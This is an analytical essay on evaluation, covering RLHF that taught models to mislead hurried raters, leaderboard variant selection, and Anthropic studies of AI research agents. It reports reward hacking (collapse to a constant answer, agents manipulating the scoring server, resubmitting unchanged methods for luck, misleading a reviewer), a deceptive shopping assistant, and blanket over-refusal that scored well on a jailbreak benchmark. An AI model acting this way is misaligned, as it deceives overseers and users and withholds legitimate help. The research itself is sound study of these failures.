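A model can reward itself without a judge by treating its most common answer to a question as the correct one. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, did this with Qwen2.5-Math-7B and 32 answers per question. On two of three training sets, the model's peak accuracy matched what it reached when trained on the answer key. On the third, accuracy rose for 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed, while agreement among the answers jumped, because the model had learned to give nearly the same final answer to every question. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) documents a similar case. A model correctly worked out that a solution needed 68.4 grams of sugar but gave 0 as its final answer, and it also answered 0 to a problem about a spinning wheel. It earned the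 full reward because all its attempts agreed.

Shafayat and colleagues could keep the early gains by stopping training in time. They recommend using a small set of questions with known answers to decide when to stop.

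## Models trained on human approval and then judged by it

In several of the earlier cases, human ratings were the check on an automatic evaluator, as when professional annotators exposed inflated translation scores. But developers also train models on human ratings. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward model learns from people's judgments of a model's outputs, so people are indirectly the training evaluator. If similar people judge the finished model under similar conditions, their approval is no longer an independent check.

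### Raters with a time limit

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this on two tasks with known answers. One used QuALITY, a set of questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens. They cut each question down to two options, the right answer and the most tempting wrong one, and the model had to pick one and argue for it. The answer key comes from three to five people who read the passage with no time limit. The other used APPS, a set of programming problems. A program counted as correct only if it passed every test for its problem, 34 on average.

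The researchers trained Llama 2 7B on the questions with two different reward models. The general one had learned from votes on Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare chatbots. The task-specific one had learned from people's judgements of answers and arguments in an earlier experiment. For programming, they had too few human ratings to train a reward model, so they based the reward on how raters tested programs. Raters in a pilot had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded DeepSeek-Coder-7B for passing the two easiest tests for each problem. This reward correlated with human verdicts at 0.59, nearly as high as the correlation between two humans (0.63). True correctness correlated with human verdicts at only 0.49.

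For the final evaluation, 35 freelancers judged the answers, with the passage in front of them and three minutes per question. Ten students with Python experience judged the programs. They had ten minutes each and could run the code on their own tests. Raters earned bonuses for correct verdicts. Each comparison covered 250 problems, with one output from before training and one from after, and the raters did not know which was which.

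| Task and training reward | Change in approval (points) | Raters' error rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Questions, task-specific reward model | +6.0 | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three. The raters are the training evaluator here and the answer key is the independent one, so nearly all of the rise in approval is home-field advantage. After the model was trained with the task-specific reward model, the raters misjudged its answers more than half the time.

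The false-positive rates cover only problems that the model got wrong both before and after training, about 100 per comparison. With samples of that size, chance could move the difference by roughly 13 points either way, and all three rises are larger. A few gullible raters can't explain the rises, because the error rate rose for 71% to 90% of raters, depending on the task and reward. The raters hadn't become lazier either, since they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the original's (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests.

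Training made the models better at defending wrong answers. Before training, the model sometimes began by arguing for one option and ended up supporting the other. Afterwards its arguments were consistent, and raters found its invented evidence more convincing. The trained model's wrong programs had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so raters gave up reading them and relied on tests.

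One wrong program passed all four tests that its rater wrote, although it passed only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. It would pass four tests drawn at random from the benchmark only about once in 200 tries (0.268⁴). The rater's tests were evidently much like the easy ones that had supplied the training reward and missed the same errors, even though the raters had never seen that reward.

Wen and colleagues also tried to detect the RLHF model's wrong programs with a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations, but it did little better than chance. A similar probe had almost perfectly detected flawed code from a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write it.

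### Hurried raters and a reward that could not see the passage

When Wen and colleagues trained on true correctness instead, correctness rose, while raters' approval rose only slightly or fell. The false-positive rate also rose much less than before. This control, which used 160 of the problems, suggests that the models learned to persuade because of flaws in the reward, not because of reinforcement learning itself.

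The effect of the time limit is less clear. A 5,000-token passage is nearly 4,000 words and takes about 15 minutes to read, so a rater with three minutes could only search it for support. Wen and colleagues did not vary the time limit or compare more and less skilled raters. The answer key is indirect evidence that more time would help, since people produced it from the same passages with no time limit. But the programming raters were still misled, even though they had ten minutes and could run code.

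Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later reran part of the experiment from its published code and found a more serious problem with the questions. They report in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026) that the training left the model little to learn except persuasion. The code cut each passage to under 500 tokens, and according to GPT-4o, 86% to 88% of the shortened passages did not contain enough information to settle the question. Neither reward model received the passage. In the rerun, the policy chose the same letter for about 98% of the questions.

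Chandna and colleagues then gave the full passage to both the policy and the general reward model. They also switched to Llama 3.1 8B and had the policy reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it had gone from about 52% to about 50%. When they cut the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance.

Wen and colleagues said they had deliberately left the information out, because real raters can't check long texts either. That is a reasonable defence of withholding the passage from the reward model, but it doesn't explain why the policy shouldn't be given it. The paper does not mention the shortened passages.

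The question-answering result is therefore weak evidence that ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead. It is better evidence that human approval can be an unreliable check, because raters who had the full passage approved of the model more after training even though it had not improved, whatever caused the training to fail. The criticism applies less to the programming result, since the code cut off only about a third of the problem descriptions. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study, so it is unknown whether a model that had learned to answer correctly would also fool raters when it was wrong.

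### Choosing among models by public vote

Chatbot Arena, which supplied the votes behind Wen's general reward model, is also one of the best-known rankings of chat models. A visitor writes a prompt, sees answers from two anonymous models and votes for one. The site turns the votes into ratings with the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each model a strength π such that

P(model i beats model j) = πᵢ / (πᵢ + πⱼ).

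On the published scale, a 100-point lead means an expected win rate of about 64%. The prompts are always new, which should make the ranking hard to overfit. But the voters are largely the same sort of people from month to month, and developers can use their votes to choose between versions of a model and to train it.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined two million of these comparisons. Most of the researchers worked at Cohere, a developer whose own models compete on the site. They found that some developers could test many anonymous variants at once and publish only the score of the version they released, which is best-of-n selection applied to whole models. In a three-month period shortly before Meta launched Llama 4, Meta tested 27 variants and Google tested 10.

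The size of the gain from testing multiple variants is disputed. Singh and colleagues summarise their simulation in one place as showing a gain of about 100 points from ten variants, and in another as about 50 points from twenty. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that such figures depend entirely on how widely the simulated variants differ, which Singh and colleagues chose arbitrarily. It estimates the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, falling to zero as new votes come in.

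Singh and colleagues also submitted two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. LMArena replies that the difference is ordinary noise because the confidence intervals overlap. The difference is noise, but a developer who can withdraw the lower score benefits from it. The intervals extended about 20 points either way, which implies a standard error of about 10. With errors of that size, the best of 27 identical variants would score about 20 points too high on average.

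New votes remove that luck, but they don't remove an advantage that comes from suiting the voters' taste, just as new test items don't remove the advantage of suiting a judge that stays the same. LMArena regards any lasting gain as real improvement, and says a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. This is right if the goal is to satisfy the voters' preferences. But if voters overrate something, such as a confident tone, selecting models by their votes will favour it, and later votes will favour it too.

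Llama 4 is an example of a model fitted to the site's voters. In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduces, the operators said that Meta had entered a version customised to optimise for human preference and should have made this clearer. They then added the openly released version as a separate entry.

### Training on the leaderboard's data

Singh and colleagues estimated that Google's and OpenAI's models had each received about a fifth of the site's data, while 83 open-weight models together had received about 30%. This data can help a developer prepare for later votes because prompts recur. In January 2025, 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 appeared again word for word.

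To measure the benefit, they fine-tuned three versions of a 7-billion-parameter Cohere model, with the same amount of training but different shares of data from the site. They tested the three versions on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, and on Arena-Hard, whose prompts come from the same site. On Arena-Hard, GPT-4o judged their answers against those of Llama 3.1 8B.

| Share of training data from the site | Win rate on Arena-Hard | Score on MMLU |
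|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, while the MMLU score fell slightly. LMArena points out that Arena-Hard uses a model as judge instead of human votes, so the result doesn't measure a gain on the leaderboard. The objection is fair, even though Arena-Hard's rankings usually match those from human votes closely.

MMLU is also a poor independent check here, because training on chat conversations could make a model's answers to chat prompts much better without teaching it new facts. The experiment shows that the gain is narrow, but it can't show how much of the gain a second evaluator would confirm on the same prompts.

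### The rules in 2026

LMArena now calls itself Arena. Its policy *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, last updated on 30 April 2026, still allows developers to test several unreleased variants, receive the results privately and withdraw a variant during testing. A later version, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, keeps these provisions. Singh and colleagues had asked the operators to publish every score and to limit how many variants can be tested at a time, for example to three, but Arena has done neither. Arena gives developers conversation data from the tests to help them improve their models. According to its *FAQ*, it supports itself by selling evaluations to AI labs and other customers.

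The leaderboard's rules on lucky scores have become stricter. In its 2025 reply, LMArena promised to mark a score as provisional only if the developer had tested more than ten variants in parallel. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records a broader rule from 18 September 2025, under which any model tested anonymously before release carries a "preliminary" tag until it has collected enough new votes. This addresses the random error in the winning variant's score, but not the selection of variants that suit voters' taste.

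Arena corrects for some biases it can measure. In May 2026 it began to count votes from comparisons it inserts into ongoing chats. These votes favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the model that had written the earlier replies. Arena estimates both effects and removes them from the ratings. It has also added rankings that don't rely on votes alone. Agent Arena, from June 2026, counts user behaviour such as downloading a file or asking for another attempt, and the Alignment Index, from October, tracks failures such as unauthorised actions. These signals come closer to measuring whether the work was good, although Arena uses a language-model judge for at least one of the Agent Arena measures.

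### Quick approval and careful checking

Whether human raters count as independent depends on what they do before giving a verdict. Professional translation annotators compare each passage with its source and mark the errors, and the contest systems had not been trained on their verdicts. A visitor to a leaderboard may spend a minute on two answers and judge them mostly by how they look. If a model was trained on votes like that, further votes will mainly confirm what the reward model already predicted.

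Extra time and tools help only if they give the rater information that the training evaluator lacked. Wen's programming raters had extra time and tools, but used them to write the same kind of easy tests that had determined the reward. The benchmark's full test suite caught the incorrect programs because it covered cases missing from both the raters' tests and the tests used for the reward.

Sometimes the evaluator judges advice without knowing what happens after the user takes it. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that RLHF raised the share of responses with a perfect satisfaction rating to more than 80%, while all four kinds of misleading language it measured became more common on a shopping benchmark. *RLHS* (2025) also reports on a shopping assistant, built on Llama 2 7B and trained with immediate feedback. Satisfaction rose steadily, but the assistant's real usefulness to the buyer fell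 until it was negative. In one case, it falsely claimed that a product had the 8K resolution the buyer wanted. An assistant trained with feedback given after a simulation of what followed the purchase said that the product lacked it.

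## Automated alignment research scored on weak-to-strong supervision

Human approval stops being a useful training signal once people can no longer tell whether a model's answers are right. Research on weak-to-strong supervision studies this problem using a small language model in place of the people. In April 2026 Anthropic published a study in which AI agents worked on this problem and a server scored their results. The agents used the scores to choose which research methods to keep and develop, so the server was the training evaluator for the methods, although the scores were not used to train the agents themselves. Unlike the judges and reward models in the earlier cases, this evaluator had the correct answers.

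### Learning from a weaker model's labels

The setup comes from Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, and has three steps:

1. Train a small model, the weak teacher, on correct labels, then have it label new examples.
2. Train a larger model, the strong student, on the teacher's labels, mistakes included.
3. Train another copy of the larger model on correct labels. Its accuracy is the ceiling.

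A student that simply imitated its teacher would repeat the teacher's mistakes. The hope is that the strong model already has a good grasp of the task from pretraining, and that imperfect labels are enough to bring it out. Burns and colleagues measure success by the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher).

Suppose the teacher's accuracy is 60%, the student's is 75% and the ceiling is 80%. The PGR is (75 − 60)/(80 − 60) = 0.75. A student no better than its teacher scores 0, and a worse one scores below 0. Each percentage point of student accuracy is worth 0.05 of PGR here, so a small error in measuring accuracy causes a sizeable error in the score.

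On standard language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap when it learned from a GPT-2-level teacher. When the task was to predict which of two chat responses people prefer, as a reward model does, plain training on the weak labels usually recovered about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%. Anthropic's agents worked on a version of this harder task.

### Nine agents and a scoring server

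In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues used Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat as the teacher and Qwen3-4B-Base as the student. They built three datasets with binary labels: which of two chat responses is better, whether a mathematics solution is correct, and whether a program is correct. Two of the researchers then spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier work. Their best PGR on the chat data was 0.23.

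Next, nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents took over the chat task. Each had its own workspace and a deliberately vague starting direction, such as using interpretability tools or reweighting the training data. An agent proposed a method, trained the student with it and sent the student's predictions for the test items to the server, which compared them with the hidden labels and returned a PGR. The agent then used its own scores, along with findings and code the others had shared, to decide what to try next. It could submit as often as it liked.

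After five days and about 800 agent-hours, the agents' best method had a PGR of 0.97, meaning the student was almost as accurate as a copy trained on correct labels. The work cost about $18,000. The researchers' score of 0.23 isn't fully comparable, because they tuned existing methods, while the agents could invent new ones and started with the researchers' code.

Wen and colleagues describe five of the agents' methods, with scores from 0.62 to 0.93. The simplest, at 0.68, trains the student first on the half of the examples where the teacher is most confident, then on all of them. The highest-scoring, at 0.93, searches the student's internal activations for a direction that separates good responses from bad. It gives more weight to the teacher's labels where they agree with that direction, and averages the predictions of 16 trained models.

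*Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), Anthropic's summary of the study, reports that the agents also manipulated the scoring in ways none of the researchers had predicted, and that the researchers detected and disqualified those entries. Disqualifying those entries doesn't remove the ordinary effect of choosing methods by their scores.

### Scores on new data and on Claude Sonnet 4

The 0.97 comes from held-out data. The chat test set has four sources. Two of them, HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, also supplied the training items. The other two, RM-Bench and RewardBench 2, did not, so their items are out-of-distribution. The server had scored the agents on these same test items throughout the search. Wen and colleagues conclude that the methods generalise well to held-out chat data, but they report no separate result for chat items that the server had never used, so the home-field advantage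 on the chat task is unknown.

The mathematics and coding datasets provide a more independent check because the agents had not developed these methods on them. Wen and colleagues tested two methods on these datasets, allowing changes to numerical settings but no added or removed components. The top method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, the latter about double the human baseline. The second method scored 0.75 on mathematics but made performance worse on coding. It relies heavily on the student's predictions before any training, which were much less accurate for programs than for mathematics.

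The last check used Claude Sonnet 4 on Anthropic's production training infrastructure, with data on which chat responses people find more helpful. The best configuration gained 0.5 points on a held-out evaluation, which was within the noise.

Accounts differ on which method failed in this trial. Anthropic's summary says it was the agents' most effective method, as does The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*. The technical account by Wen and colleagues says it was a label-correction method that had scored 0.78 on the chat task. The technical account is probably right, since it names the method and describes what went wrong. If so, the trial provides little evidence about the method that scored 0.97.

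The label-correction method works as follows:

1. Ask the strong model, before training, which of two responses is better. Vary the prompt and the order of the responses, and record how strongly the model leans each way.
2. Estimate how reliable the teacher's label is on each example, given the teacher's confidence and how consistently the strong model leans.
3. Combine the two using Bayes' rule to get a probability that each response is the better one.
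4. Train the student on these probabilities, then use its predictions to improve them. Do this twice.

Suppose the strong model leans 70% towards response A, but the teacher prefers B, and the teacher is right on 60% of such examples. The probability that A is better is

(0.7 × 0.4) / (0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.6) = 0.61,

so the method overrules the teacher. If the strong model leans only 55% towards A, the probability falls to 0.45 and the teacher's label stands. In the production trial, the base model's leanings were too weak to correct many labels, and the student was left with more or less what the teacher had said.

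### How unlimited scoring turns a test set into a validation set

Developers use a validation set to choose between versions of a system and a test set to measure the version they chose. The same items can serve either purpose, but they are a test set only if their scores don't influence any choice. According to *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015), repeatedly consulting a held-out set and adapting to the results can easily lead to overfitting to that set. Wen and colleagues concede that with unlimited scoring "our test set is a validation set".

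An example with invented numbers shows how much luck this could add. Suppose an agent trains 100 equally good models with the same method, changing only the random seed, and tests them on 2,000 items. At an accuracy of about 75%, each score has a standard error of about 1 point. If the measurement errors are independent, the best score will be about 2.5 points too high. With a 20-point gap between teacher and ceiling, that adds 0.125 to the PGR. The real figure for one round would be smaller, because models trained with the same method tend to get the same items right, but the agent could add to it by building on the winner and selecting again.

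Burns and colleagues too checked their methods against correct labels while developing them, but as a precaution they kept GPT-4 and about half of the language tasks out of that process. Wen and colleagues found that capping submissions helped only at very strict limits, such as ten submissions over hundreds of agent-hours.

Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, give a formula for the worst case. Suppose the validation set can influence the final model only by selecting one of M possible messages. Then, with a probability of at least 1 − δ, the model's error on the validation set differs from its true error by at most

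√(ln(2M/δ) / (2n)),

where n is the number of validation items. More feedback allows more possible messages, which loosens the guarantee. In one of their examples, an agent can submit 50 models and learns only whether each one beats the previous best. With 5,000 items, the limit is 2.4 points for the first model and 4.7 for the seventh improvement. When the agent receives exact scores and can submit without limit, M grows so quickly that the formula soon guarantees nothing.

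Even without a guarantee against overfitting, Bertran and colleagues mostly didn't find it. They ran Claude agents on eight machine-learning tasks for up to several hundred rounds with ordinary numerical scores. Results on the validation set stayed close to results on a separate, unseen set throughout. To produce overfitting, they had to give the agents the validation examples and tell them to maximise the score at all costs. Even then, the validation result was more than 10% better than the result on the unseen set at only 38 of 102 checkpoints.

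Their explanation is that good training strategies can be described briefly. A fresh agent with no access to the validation set received a description of at most 32 tokens. At 38 of 41 checkpoints, its model came within 5% of the original or beat it. Strategies that exploited particular validation items could not be reproduced from short descriptions. In the experiment that induced overfitting, the fresh agent received up to 128 tokens and failed to reproduce the result at each of the 38 overfitted checkpoints and at 6 of the other 64.

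This is good evidence that repeated scoring alone didn't produce most of the rise from 0.23 to 0.97. If the gap between teacher and ceiling was 20 points, that rise is worth nearly 15 points of accuracy. When Bertran and colleagues limited feedback to better or not better, the two sets differed by at most 1.9 points on the five classification tasks. However, Wen's agents had more room to overfit. They held the test items, without labels, and submitted predictions for each one, whereas Bertran's agents never saw the validation items in the ordinary runs. (For an August 2026 follow-up, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had agents submit trained models and hid the test examples.)

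Other research agents do lose some performance between validation and test. *AIRA_2* (2026) cites results from MLE-bench, a benchmark built from machine-learning competitions. Agents there would have won medals 9 to 13 percentage points more often if they had chosen their final entry by test score instead of validation score. The paper attributes this gap to gamed metrics and the use of one validation set for both search and final selection. The gap overstates the loss, though, because choosing by test score also favors entries that were lucky on the test.

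### Dataset shortcuts and out-of-distribution items

A method can also score well by using a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label without the skill the dataset is meant to test. In the mathematics dataset, the most common answer to a problem was usually correct, so a method could label solutions by counting answers, without using the weak teacher or judging any mathematics. The programs in the coding dataset came from several language models, some of which were right more often than others, so guessing which model wrote a program helped predict whether it worked. A method that relies on either shortcut can have a high PGR but doesn't help anyone supervise a stronger model.

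Out-of-distribution items are the usual way to detect shortcuts, but here the methods that used shortcuts also scored well on those items. This seems to be because Wen and colleagues changed the questions, while the shortcuts came from how they had assembled the candidate solutions. For mathematics, they replaced questions from a large training collection with problems from the AIME competition, and for coding they used harder problems from the same source. If they assembled the candidate solutions in the same way for the new questions, the most common answer was still usually right and the models' programs were still recognisable.

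Wen and colleagues ran the search on the chat data because they considered it more resistant to shortcuts, and they advise testing agents' ideas on entirely new datasets. The top method's score of 0.94 on mathematics is valuable because a method that depended on a peculiarity of the chat data, or on luck with particular chat items, should not have done nearly as well there. However, adjusting a method's settings for mathematics or coding could favour versions that happen to benefit from shortcuts in those datasets.

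### Why the gain may have disappeared in production

Wen and colleagues suspect that they failed to get good judgements out of Sonnet 4's base model. They asked it only for a single-token choice between A and B, without letting it reason first. This explanation fits the label-correction method, which can do little when the strong model barely favours either answer. It also fits the failure on coding, where the transferred method depended on similarly poor initial predictions. But Wen and colleagues proposed it after seeing the result, and have not reported a second trial with better questioning.

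They also say that the agents' ideas tend to exploit structure specific to the models and datasets on which the agents found them. This is close to saying that the methods overfitted, but overfitting to the test items differs from overfitting to the setup. A method overfitted to the test items would score lower on new chat items with the same Qwen models, while one overfitted to the setup might score just as well on those items and still fail with another model. The server rewarded whatever worked for one pair of small models on one kind of data, so the search could favour methods overfitted to that setup even if every score was accurate.

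The production trial can't distinguish these explanations because it changed the model, the data and the training infrastructure at once. Its result is also hard to compare with the earlier ones because the researchers report a gain in points instead of a PGR, and how much of the gap half a point closes depends on the size of the gap. A gain within the noise also doesn't show that the true effect was zero.

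People currently have to settle such questions by judgement. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) cite the study in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* as an example of agents optimising against alignment metrics. They say the hard tasks for humans at this stage include deciding whether a result carries over to other settings and whether a model has improved on the underlying property or only on the metric.

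Experiments could settle some of this. Running the methods that scored 0.97 and 0.78 unchanged on new chat items from the original sources, with the same Qwen models, would measure overfitting to the test items. Using a new chat dataset with the same models would test whether the results depend on the data, and using a larger student on the original data would test whether they depend on the model. Each training run in the original setup takes less than two hours.

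## Automated alignment research scored on safety benchmarks and audits

Four months after the weak-to-strong study, Anthropic published another study of AI agents doing alignment research, this time on problems that public benchmarks already measure. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had Claude Opus 4.8 agents devise training methods against ten failures, such as deception and sycophancy (giving in to a user who is wrong). The agents used benchmark scores to decide which methods to develop, so the benchmarks were the training evaluator. Two further evaluators then tested the best methods: a benchmark the agents never saw, and conversations in which an AI auditor tries to provoke bad behaviour and an AI judge grades the result.

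### Scoring a training method

For each failure, Chen and colleagues picked an open model of 2 to 7 billion parameters with plenty of room to improve. Five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. In each round, an agent read the others' results, proposed a method and trained the model for about 30 minutes on one GPU. It then submitted the model to a separate evaluator, which returned scores on three to five benchmarks. A monitor, also Claude Opus 4.8, read the code beforehand and rejected methods that used benchmark data or text from a stronger model.

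The score starts from the share of the possible improvement, or headroom, that a method achieves on each benchmark:

share closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline),

where the baseline is the untrained model's score and 1 is perfect. The overall score is the geometric mean of these shares. With three benchmarks, that means multiplying the shares and taking the cube root.

Suppose a model starts at 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 on three benchmarks, and training raises it to 0.7, 0.6 and 0.8. It has closed 0.5, 0.2 and 0.5 of the headroom, and the overall score is the geometric mean of these fractions, 37%. If the second benchmark had stayed at 0.5, an ordinary average would still give 33%, but the geometric mean would be zero. A method therefore has to improve results on every benchmark to score above zero, and the weakest result lowers the total. The winning sycophancy method closed 67.7% of the headroom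 on one benchmark and 33.3% on another but scored only 26.4% overall, which implies it closed less than 10% on the third.

The evaluator also disqualified any method that significantly lowered the model's results in mathematics, general knowledge or instruction-following, but this check could miss a drop of 11 to 13 points. All ten winning methods lowered instruction-following scores, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points.

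### Benchmarks, hidden benchmarks and audits

The agents raised the score for every failure, though by very different amounts.

| Failure | Methods scored | Best score on optimised benchmarks | What the hidden benchmark tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 44 | 96% | Text adventures that set points against ethics |
| Deception | 163 | 82% | New situations that reward lying |
| Prompt injection | 151 | 79% | Hidden instructions met while using tools |
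| Jailbreaks | 152 | 67% | An unseen family of attacks |
| Social bias | 170 | 60% | Two-person stories with new occupations |
| Privacy violation | 209 | 57% | A regulation held back from an optimised benchmark |
| Power seeking | 162 | 41% | Other games from an optimised benchmark |
| Hallucination | 200 | 40% | Whether summaries match their sources |
| Concealing uncertainty | 188 | 39% | Science questions |
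| Sycophancy | 221 | 26% | False premises over several turns |

The top method for each failure beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmarks in all ten cases. Some of these benchmarks are more independent of the optimised ones than others. For power seeking and privacy, the hidden benchmarks are other parts of a benchmark that the agents were already optimising, so a method that had learned a peculiarity of its format could do well on both the optimised and hidden parts. The hidden prompt-injection benchmark is a harder test because the model has to act as an agent instead of just answering.

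The audits used Petri, an open-source tool that Anthropic launched in October 2025 and has used to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. An auditor model invents a scenario and runs the conversation with the model under test, then a judge model scores the transcript. In this study, the judge scored the worst behaviour in each transcript from 1 (safest) to 10. The best method for each failure scored safer than the untrained model in almost every comparison, whether the conversation lasted one, three or five turns. The methods also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger.

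For deception and prompt injection, Chen and colleagues also audited methods from further down the leaderboard, with 100 three-turn conversations each.

| Method's position on the leaderboard | Petri score, deception | Petri score, prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| 1st percentile | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Around the median | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

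The headroom formula also applies to the audit, where the best possible score is 1. The winning prompt-injection method closed 79% of the headroom on the optimised benchmarks and 86% in the audit. The winning deception method closed 82% on the benchmarks but 28% in the audit. This gap of 54 percentage points is too rough to measure home-field advantage, because the audit grades a model on its worst moment with an adversary and may be harder than the benchmarks. But the prompt-injection audit graded models in the same way, and the share of headroom closed did not fall.

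In both cases, nearly all the improvement in the audit came from the lower half of the leaderboard. The median deception method did as well as the winner, and the median prompt-injection method gained 6.2 points to the winner's 6.6. Chen and colleagues suggest that the benchmarks may stop providing useful signal beyond a certain point, that such small models may have little room left to become safer, or that returns may be diminishing without reaching zero. The flattening also resembles the early part of the curves that Gao and colleagues found for reward models, but four methods per failure are too few to distinguish these explanations. The lowest-ranked deception method had a positive benchmark score but did significantly worse in the audit than no training at all.

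A higher benchmark score did not always mean a safer model in the Petri audit. In a separate run, agents could train only methods that a judge model rated as surprising. For sycophancy, the winner of this run scored 34%, compared with 23% for the winner without the restriction, but it did worse in the audit and was barely safer than the untrained model. For power seeking, both winners scored 41%, but the one from the restricted run was far safer in the audit.

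### What happens with only one benchmark

Chen and colleagues tested whether the variety of benchmarks mattered by giving one team of agents a single benchmark, Open Prompt Injection, to optimise. The team's winning method closed 70.9% of the headroom on that benchmark. On two prompt-injection benchmarks that the team had not optimised, the figures were −11.9% and 2.0%, so the model got worse on the first.

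The same method closed 69.4% of the headroom on the fourth benchmark, InjecAgent, which was the main study's hidden benchmark for prompt injection. A researcher who had optimised for one benchmark and checked only InjecAgent would have concluded that the method generalised well. A method can therefore succeed on a single hidden benchmark and fail elsewhere, which also limits what the main study's ten successes can establish.

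A larger repeat used three teams of eight agents, each optimising for a different jailbreak benchmark. The median agent's best method closed 69.3% of the headroom in the HarmBench team, 24.2% in the JailbreakBench team and 79.2% in the StrongREJECT team. Chen and colleagues then tested each team's winner on three benchmarks that the team had not optimised for. On a scale from 0 to 1, each winner's average score changed by at most 0.03.

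Making a model refuse more requests of every kind was an easy way to do well on a single benchmark, so the teams also had to pass a check on whether the model still answered harmless questions. On HarmBench, the methods that failed this check closed an average of 80.1% of the headroom, compared with 28.6% for those that passed, so scoring on HarmBench alone would have favored models that refused too many harmless requests. In the worst case, the model complied with only 6% of harmless requests, against a required minimum of 58%.

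### The luck of the best score

The agents' results are the best of about 150 scored methods, and Chen and colleagues note that taking the maximum of so many noisy scores biases the result upwards. The bias can be roughly estimated. The benchmarks have about 200 test items on average, so a score near 0.5 has a standard error of about 3.5 points, or 7% of the headroom. For a geometric mean of three such benchmarks with similar gains, it is about 4%. If all 150 methods were equally good and their errors were independent, the best would look about 11 percentage points better than it was. The real bias should be smaller, because the methods differed in quality and faced the same items. But a few points matter much more to the sycophancy result of 26% than to the deception result of 82%.

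Some agents tried to exploit this noise. A monitor flagged 39 of 1,601 attempts as cheating, and in 26 of the 39 an agent had resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a better score. One agent called this "a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Ten of the flagged attempts involved training data that imitated a benchmark's format, and eight involved misleading the reviewer about a forbidden step. Only one of the 39 reached the top three on its leaderboard, and it was a lucky repeat of a method that already worked.

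Selection also affects the comparison with people. Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 safety researchers, who had up to eight hours for each idea. The agents' best methods beat the researchers' ideas on all seven failures the researchers addressed, for example by 67% to 10% on jailbreaks. But the researchers could not see a score and revise their ideas, whereas the agents had more than a hundred attempts at most failures. For this reason, Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison of people and agents.

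### How independent were the later checks?

Chen and colleagues also used the hidden benchmark to choose among the leading methods for each failure, and sent the one with the best score to the audits and the larger models. They call the hidden benchmark a validation set for that choice and Petri the test. This doesn't affect the finding that the top method won on all ten hidden benchmarks, because that method was the one that led on the optimised benchmarks. The results on larger models are weaker evidence, since the hidden benchmark was used both to choose the method and to measure its success. But with only about three candidates per failure, the choice can't have inflated those results much by chance.

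Nobody selected methods by their Petri scores in the main study, so Petri comes closest to an independent evaluator. But Claude Sonnet 4.6 was both the auditor and the judge, and its instructions were to provoke the behaviour that the benchmarks measured. The audit could therefore reveal that a method worked only in the benchmarks' format, but probably not that the study's definition of the failure was mistaken.

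Favouritism towards Claude's text is an unlikely explanation for the gains, because the models under test were Qwen, Phi, Llama, Gemma and Olmo, and the rules barred agents from training them on text from Claude. An error shared by Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 4.6 is harder to rule out. If both misjudge what counts as an honest answer in the same way, one could have designed training towards that error and the other could have rewarded the result.

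Judges from different companies apply the same rubric differently. In Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair of answers as even-handed although one was polite and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked. Claude gave such pairs lower scores. A second judge might therefore have changed the ranking of the methods as well as their scores. According to Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, the tool's current documentation, users specify the auditor and the judge separately, so they only need to change settings to run an audit with judges from several companies.

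### Do Claude judges favour Claude models?

The question matters more for Anthropic's system cards, the reports that accompany new models, because Claude models audit and judge other Claude models in them. Anthropic tests for favouritism by having a judge grade transcripts of an agent that sometimes misbehaves. It tells the judge either that Claude produced a transcript or that another company's model did. The bias is the difference between the judge's average scores under the two labels, measured on a ten-point scale.

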